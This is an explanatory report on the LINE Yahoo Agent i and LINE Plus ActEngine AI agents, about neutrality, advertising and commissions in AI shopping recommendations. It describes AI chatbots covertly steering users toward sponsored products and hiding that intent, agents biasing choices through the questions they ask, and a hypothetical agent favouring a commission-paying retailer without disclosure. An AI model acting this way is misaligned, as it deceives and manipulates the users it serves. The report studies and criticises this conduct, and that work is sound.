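FX News Group's *LINE Plus introduces B2B platform ‘ActEngine AI’* describes both types. The customer service agent handles a case from the first reply to the solution, including complaints, and carries out the company's procedures. The sales agent contacts customers without waiting for a question. It analyzes what they order, how often they visit and how strongly they respond to discounts, then decides whom to contact, when, and with what offer. LINE Plus is also preparing voice agents and wants to expand into finance and retail.

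LINE Plus has published results from a customer using ActEngine AI, but LINE Yahoo hasn't published any for AI Mode or Agent i Biz. *Introducing ActEngine AI* (2026) reports that the customer service agent at LINE MAN Wongnai, a Thai delivery platform, cut handling time by more than 60% and was 16% more accurate than human staff. If the staff were right 80% of the time, the agent would be right about 93% of the time, or 96% if LINE Plus meant percentage points.

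These are large improvements, but the comparison is only fair if the agent and the staff handled similar cases. If the agent answered "Where is my order?" and passed refund disputes to people, it would look faster and more accurate even if it were no better at the same work. LINE Plus could make the comparison fair by assigning incoming cases at random to the agent or to staff. LINE Yahoo could run the same test with the first restaurants that use AI Mode, and count how many guests get the table they booked when they arrive.

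## Advertising, commissions and neutral recommendations

The shops and restaurants that LINE Yahoo wants to connect to Agent i are also the businesses most likely to pay for it. This gives the company a conflict of interest, because users want the best rice cooker while every manufacturer wants to sell them its own.

### What "neutral" can mean

A recommendation can be neutral in at least four senses:

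1. No payment changes the ranking.
2. The company's own shops get no advantage.
3. The signals behind the ranking are themselves fair.
4. The user can see why the agent chose an item.

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it ranks products purely by sales, manufacturers can't pay it for a higher place, but an excellent new product still starts at the bottom. An agent that discloses that a manufacturer paid for the top place tells the user why the product is there, but payment still decided the placement.

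Kato brought up neutrality at the July 2026 hearing after LINE Yahoo played a promotional film in which a Mother's Day gift suddenly appeared with its price. According to the minutes from the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), the executive replied that Agent i doesn't favour companies that pay LINE Yahoo or choose products to benefit LINE Yahoo itself, and that neither staff nor business partners adjust the ranking. The executive later added that a company's advertising spending and its relationship with LINE Yahoo would not affect the answers, and called this a basic principle.

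That promise is clear about payments and fairly clear about the company's own shops, but much weaker on fair signals and explanations.

### How far the promise goes

Nothing suggests that LINE Yahoo sells places in the ranking, and it would be embarrassing for the company to start after promising a public body that it won't. But advertising can affect the ranking even if nobody adjusts it, because Agent i ranks products partly by clicks and purchases, and a manufacturer that advertises gets more of both. Suppose two equally good rice cookers each get 1,000 clicks a month, and one manufacturer buys advertisements that bring in another 500. If the ranking counts those clicks, that rice cooker will look 50% more popular. LINE Yahoo could prevent this by ignoring clicks and purchases that began with an advertisement, but the executive didn't say whether it does.

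Ranking by past sales and clicks also favours products that are already popular, even when nobody pays for placement, which puts a small manufacturer with a better product at a disadvantage. Agent i shows several products at a time, so it could reserve one place for a newer model that fits the user's conditions and compare its buyers' satisfaction with that of people who bought the other products.

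The company's own shops are a more difficult case because LINE Yahoo presumably earns more from a sale on Yahoo! Shopping than from sending a customer to a competitor. The database includes competitors' products, which is good evidence that the company is not simply promoting its own marketplace. However, the product data that competitors supply doesn't necessarily include sales figures. If the purchase and click data come mainly from LINE Yahoo's services, products that sell well on Yahoo! Shopping will have an unintended advantage.

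Shops that don't supply data have a bigger problem, because Agent i searches the web only when its databases lack enough information. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, raises a similar concern that which publishers an assistant can use as sources depends on its company's licensing deals.

An outsider could test for favouritism by finding 50 products that cost the same, including delivery, on Yahoo! Shopping and at a competitor, and counting how often Agent i lists Yahoo! Shopping first. Without favouritism, the count should be about 25, and anything from 18 to 32 could easily be chance. A count of 45 would strongly suggest favouritism.

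Users who have just told the agent their budget and room size can see part of the reason for a recommendation, but not why one of the twenty air conditioners that meet those conditions came first. In written comments to the panel, Sakashita credited LINE Yahoo with disclosing its recommendation logic to some extent, but also listed questions about agents that mostly didn't arise with search engines: why the agent recommended this product, whether there is a conflict of interest, and which data it used.

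The explanation for a recommendation should come from the ranking system's own records, for example "fits your room, within budget, bought by 4,000 people, and we earn nothing if you buy it". Asking the language model for its reasons is unreliable, because it can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the ranking.

### Advertisements in the answers

LINE Yahoo began testing advertisements in AI-generated answers on 15 December 2025, four months before it launched Agent i. LY Corporation (2025) described the test in a notice to advertisers and updated the notice on 11 May 2026 to add Agent i. The test also covered the AI answers at the top of Yahoo! JAPAN's search results.

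The advertising system uses both the user's question and the AI's answer to determine whether an advertisement is appropriate. In Agent i, advertisements appear in the response area. The test started on smartphones only, with the kind of shopping advertisements that accompany search results. Someone who asks about air conditioners for a large living room might therefore see one that a shop has paid to promote. In this design, the advertisement does not affect the answer, which is consistent with the executive's promise.

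During the test, advertisers paid nothing, but they couldn't keep their advertisements out of AI answers or find out which questions had triggered them. LINE Yahoo also left the results out of its performance reports and warned that a shop's actual traffic might not match its report.

The notice doesn't describe how LINE Yahoo labels the advertisements. A useful label would look different from the rest of the answer and appear on each advertised product, since a small "Ad" above a row of five items doesn't make clear which of them are ads.

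鳥栖 (2026) reported in *LINEヤフーがユーザー向けAIエージェント「Agent i」でAIとの対話の文脈に応じた広告配信を拡大、広告主向け課金を開始* that LINE Yahoo had expanded the advertisements that match the context of a conversation and, by 2 September 2026, had begun charging advertisers for search-linked shopping advertisements and display advertisements. Businesses that pay will probably want the reports and the off switch that the free test lacked. In November, 四谷 listed new advertising space alongside Agent i and AI Mode among LINE Yahoo's announcements for businesses.

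The executive was vaguer in July. When Otsuka asked how Agent i makes money, guessing advertising, the executive replied that LINE Yahoo was still examining several methods. It would test familiar formats such as banners and search-linked advertisements internally, the executive said, and a new kind of advertisement might emerge. The executive didn't mention in that answer that the public test of shopping advertisements had already included Agent i for more than nine weeks. "Examining" was accurate, since the advertisements weren't earning anything yet, but a panel that studies consumer protection would surely have wanted to know that users could already see them. Less than seven weeks later, the company was charging for two conventional formats.

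### Three ways to earn money

The executive named three possible sources of income: advertising, subscriptions, and commissions from businesses that gain a customer through Agent i. Each gives LINE Yahoo a different reason to change what the agent does.

A company that sells advertising earns more from conversations in which an advertisement fits. If someone asks how to get rid of a smell in a washing machine, the best answer may be to run it empty on a hot cycle, which leaves little to advertise. An answer that discusses cleaning products or a new machine leaves more room for advertisements. If LINE Yahoo tests two versions of the agent and keeps the one that earns more, the answers could gradually become more commercial, even if nobody decides to push products and the ranking doesn't change.

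Subscriptions fit users' interests best because users are the ones paying. The executive said LINE Yahoo might charge a monthly fee if the AI could do something people considered worth paying for. But Agent i is for beginners, who are probably the least willing to pay for AI, so a free version with advertisements would likely remain. A subscription also wouldn't guarantee neutral advice, since a company can charge users and still collect commissions from shops.

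The executive said LINE Yahoo would first present information neutrally, then collect a commission if the user bought something or applied for a contract. Collecting the commission afterward doesn't remove the incentive to favor some recommendations, because the company knows beforehand which shops pay. If every shop paid 3%, LINE Yahoo would earn 900 yen from a 30,000-yen rice cooker, 300 yen from a 10,000-yen one, and nothing if the agent explained how to repair the old one. If the rates differed, it would also have a reason to prefer the shops that paid most. Charging every shop the same fixed fee per sale would remove most of these incentives, but not the incentive to recommend buying something.

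### A cheaper shop and a hidden commission

Kato's first hypothetical case shows how a commission can cause trouble even when the customer saves money. Hanako uses a shopping agent in her bank's app to buy groceries. She sets a weekly budget of 10,000 yen, asks for next-day delivery, and names preferred brands or shops for staples such as milk and bread. The agent places an order every week without asking her. It reorders what is running low, substitutes similar products for anything out of stock, and splits the order among several sellers to get the lowest prices.

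One week, the agent buys from a cheaper retailer that she did not choose, instead of her usual supermarket. Nobody has told her that the agent's provider has an affiliate contract with this retailer and receives a small commission on every purchase.

She may have grounds for complaint even though she wanted low prices and got them. If the order included the milk and bread for which she had named a shop, the agent disobeyed her. For the other groceries, its choice should be compared with the shops it didn't choose. Suppose her usual supermarket charges 9,800 yen, the retailer that pays commission charges 9,500, and a third shop that pays no commission charges 9,300. She is pleased to save 300 yen but doesn't see that she could have saved another 200, which would come to about 10,400 yen over a year of weekly orders.

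If the retailer that pays commission was the cheapest, the agent might have chosen it anyway. The commission matters if the agent would have chosen differently without it. Hanako can't find this out, but the provider could rerun the order with all commissions set to zero and see whether the choice changes.

A shopper who buys through the agent never opens the retailer's page, so she wouldn't see a notice there. The message she gets afterwards should list which shop the agent used, what the provider earned, and what the cheapest alternative would have cost. She should also be able to limit the agent to shops she has approved.

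As of early December 2026, Agent i apparently doesn't place orders, so it couldn't cause this exact problem. But it could recommend the 9,500-yen shop and leave out the 9,300-yen one, and many users would follow the recommendation. LINE Yahoo is considering commissions, among other options, and would do well to decide how to disclose them before it collects any.

### Would users notice?

The executive argued that LINE Yahoo would not let advertisers influence the answers because if it did, people would stop trusting the agent and stop using it, and nobody advertises in a service without users. The executive was answering Otsuka's question about income, but the argument also applies to Hanako's case.

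The argument holds when the bias is obvious. Someone who asks for a rice cooker under 10,000 yen and gets one for 60,000 will notice, and can easily try ChatGPT instead. The argument fails if users can't detect the bias, because then they have no reason to leave, and Hanako would probably even recommend her agent to friends.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well people notice when products are being promoted to them. In two experiments with 2,012 participants in total, each person chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Of the participants who used the chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with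 22.4% of those who used the search engine. If sponsorship had no effect, the expected share would be 20%.

Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% detected the promotion. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

People might resist more when spending 30,000 yen of their own money than when choosing a free e-book, but they might also resist less, because it is harder to know which air conditioner is good value than which novel looks interesting. In LINE Yahoo's October 2025 survey, the difficulty people most often named as their main one was judging whether a price was fair, and people who can't judge a price are unlikely to notice when an agent steers them to a high one.

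The experiment also gives some support to LINE Yahoo's design. The chatbot was effective because the model itself promoted the books in conversation. A separate advertisement next to an unbiased answer is closer to the search engine condition, where sponsorship had little effect. The executive was therefore right to make a principle of the distinction between advertising beside the answer and advertising within it.

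An agent can also influence a choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a simulation where only the policy for asking questions changes and the component that recommends products has no information about sponsorship. For example, if a sponsored rice cooker has the best heating method, the agent might ask which heating method the buyer prefers but never ask whether the cooker should be easy to clean. The buyer answers truthfully, and the sponsored model ranks first as a result. The test concerns what is possible in principle and doesn't measure harm to real shoppers.

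This matters for Agent i because the shopping agent starts by asking questions and suggesting criteria. A promise not to adjust the ranking doesn't cover which questions the agent asks. LINE Yahoo could extend the promise to the questions, or show users the criteria the agent did not ask about.

Complaints probably won't reveal such bias, just as they don't reveal dependence. Kato had asked the National Consumer Affairs Center for its records of complaints about AI and had so far received 50. But the summaries are limited to about 60 characters, and many didn't mention AI.

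### How AI agents choose when nobody pays them

Language models choose products in odd ways even when no sponsor is involved. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an AI agent eight products in two rows of four and asked it to buy one. They created 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In every scenario they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so they could separate the effect of a product's position from that of its quality.

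All three models in this experiment favoured the top row. With everything else equal, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row multiplied its odds of being chosen over a rival by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the left column. The researchers estimated that it would choose the top-left of eight identical products about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an unbiased agent.

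Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an agent gets from a database. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

The models were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those tagged "Overall Pick". Whoever awards the "Overall Pick" tag can therefore influence what an agent chooses. A marketplace could steer agents toward its own products, without paying anyone, by giving the tag mostly to those products.

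Sellers can influence agents too. The researchers had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent, and a single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Allouah and colleagues tested Agent i. Unlike the mock shop, LINE Yahoo's system ranks products by data from earlier users before showing several of them. This leaves the language model less room to choose, although it may still describe one of the top products more warmly than the others. The models in the mock shop are also more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Since a single update reversed a preference, LINE Yahoo should repeat such a test each time it changes models. It would only have to shuffle the list it gives the model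 and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

The models handled sponsored products differently in the two experiments because their instructions differed. By default, they avoided products labeled "Sponsored", but they promoted sponsored products very effectively when their operator wanted them to. Users can't see an operator's instructions, so they have to rely on what the operator says about them.

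Users do have one defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on them with twelve models, and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens, or roughly two dozen English words, removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Beginners are unlikely to know such a prompt, but LINE Yahoo could make the shopping agent show one of its comparison tables by default.

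### Rules on disclosure

Magome, who works for an advertising company, asked Kato where persuasion becomes distortion, since all advertising tries to make a product attractive. Kato answered that marketing distorts consumers' choices when they don't understand its purpose, and that AI makes this old problem worse. By that standard, a clearly marked advertisement in Agent i is acceptable, but Hanako's commission is not.

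Japanese law treats hidden advertising similarly. Since October 2023, a rule under the law against misleading representations has prohibited businesses from promoting their own products in a way consumers can't easily recognise as promotion. An unlabelled shopping advertisement in Agent i could break this rule. Hanako's case is less certain, because the rule applies to the business that sells the product and depends on whether that business had a say in the promotion. If the retailer paid a commission but had no say in how the agent promoted the product, the rule may not cover the retailer, and it isn't aimed at the agent's provider.

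Under a law on digital platforms, LINE Yahoo also reports to Japan's economy ministry on its advertising business. LINEヤフー's *Yahoo!広告 2024年度 定期報告書* (2025) has sections on complaints and disputes, the disclosure of terms, and mutual understanding with the businesses concerned. It covers a period before advertisements began appearing in AI answers. A later report could usefully explain what advertisers in Agent i can control and what they can find out about where their advertisements appear.

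By comparison, OpenAI was testing "sponsored agents" with some advertisers in the United States in September 2026, according to 최 (2026) in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. A user who clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT can ask the advertiser's AI agent about the product. OpenAI says it clearly marks this conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversations.

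This is more intrusive than a banner, because the sponsored agent can argue back. But people know whom they are talking to, as they do when a salesperson in an electronics shop wears a manufacturer's badge. LINE Yahoo could do the same when it connects Agent i to agents on LINE Official Accounts. Agent i would compare the restaurants, and each restaurant's agent would speak only for that restaurant, under its name.
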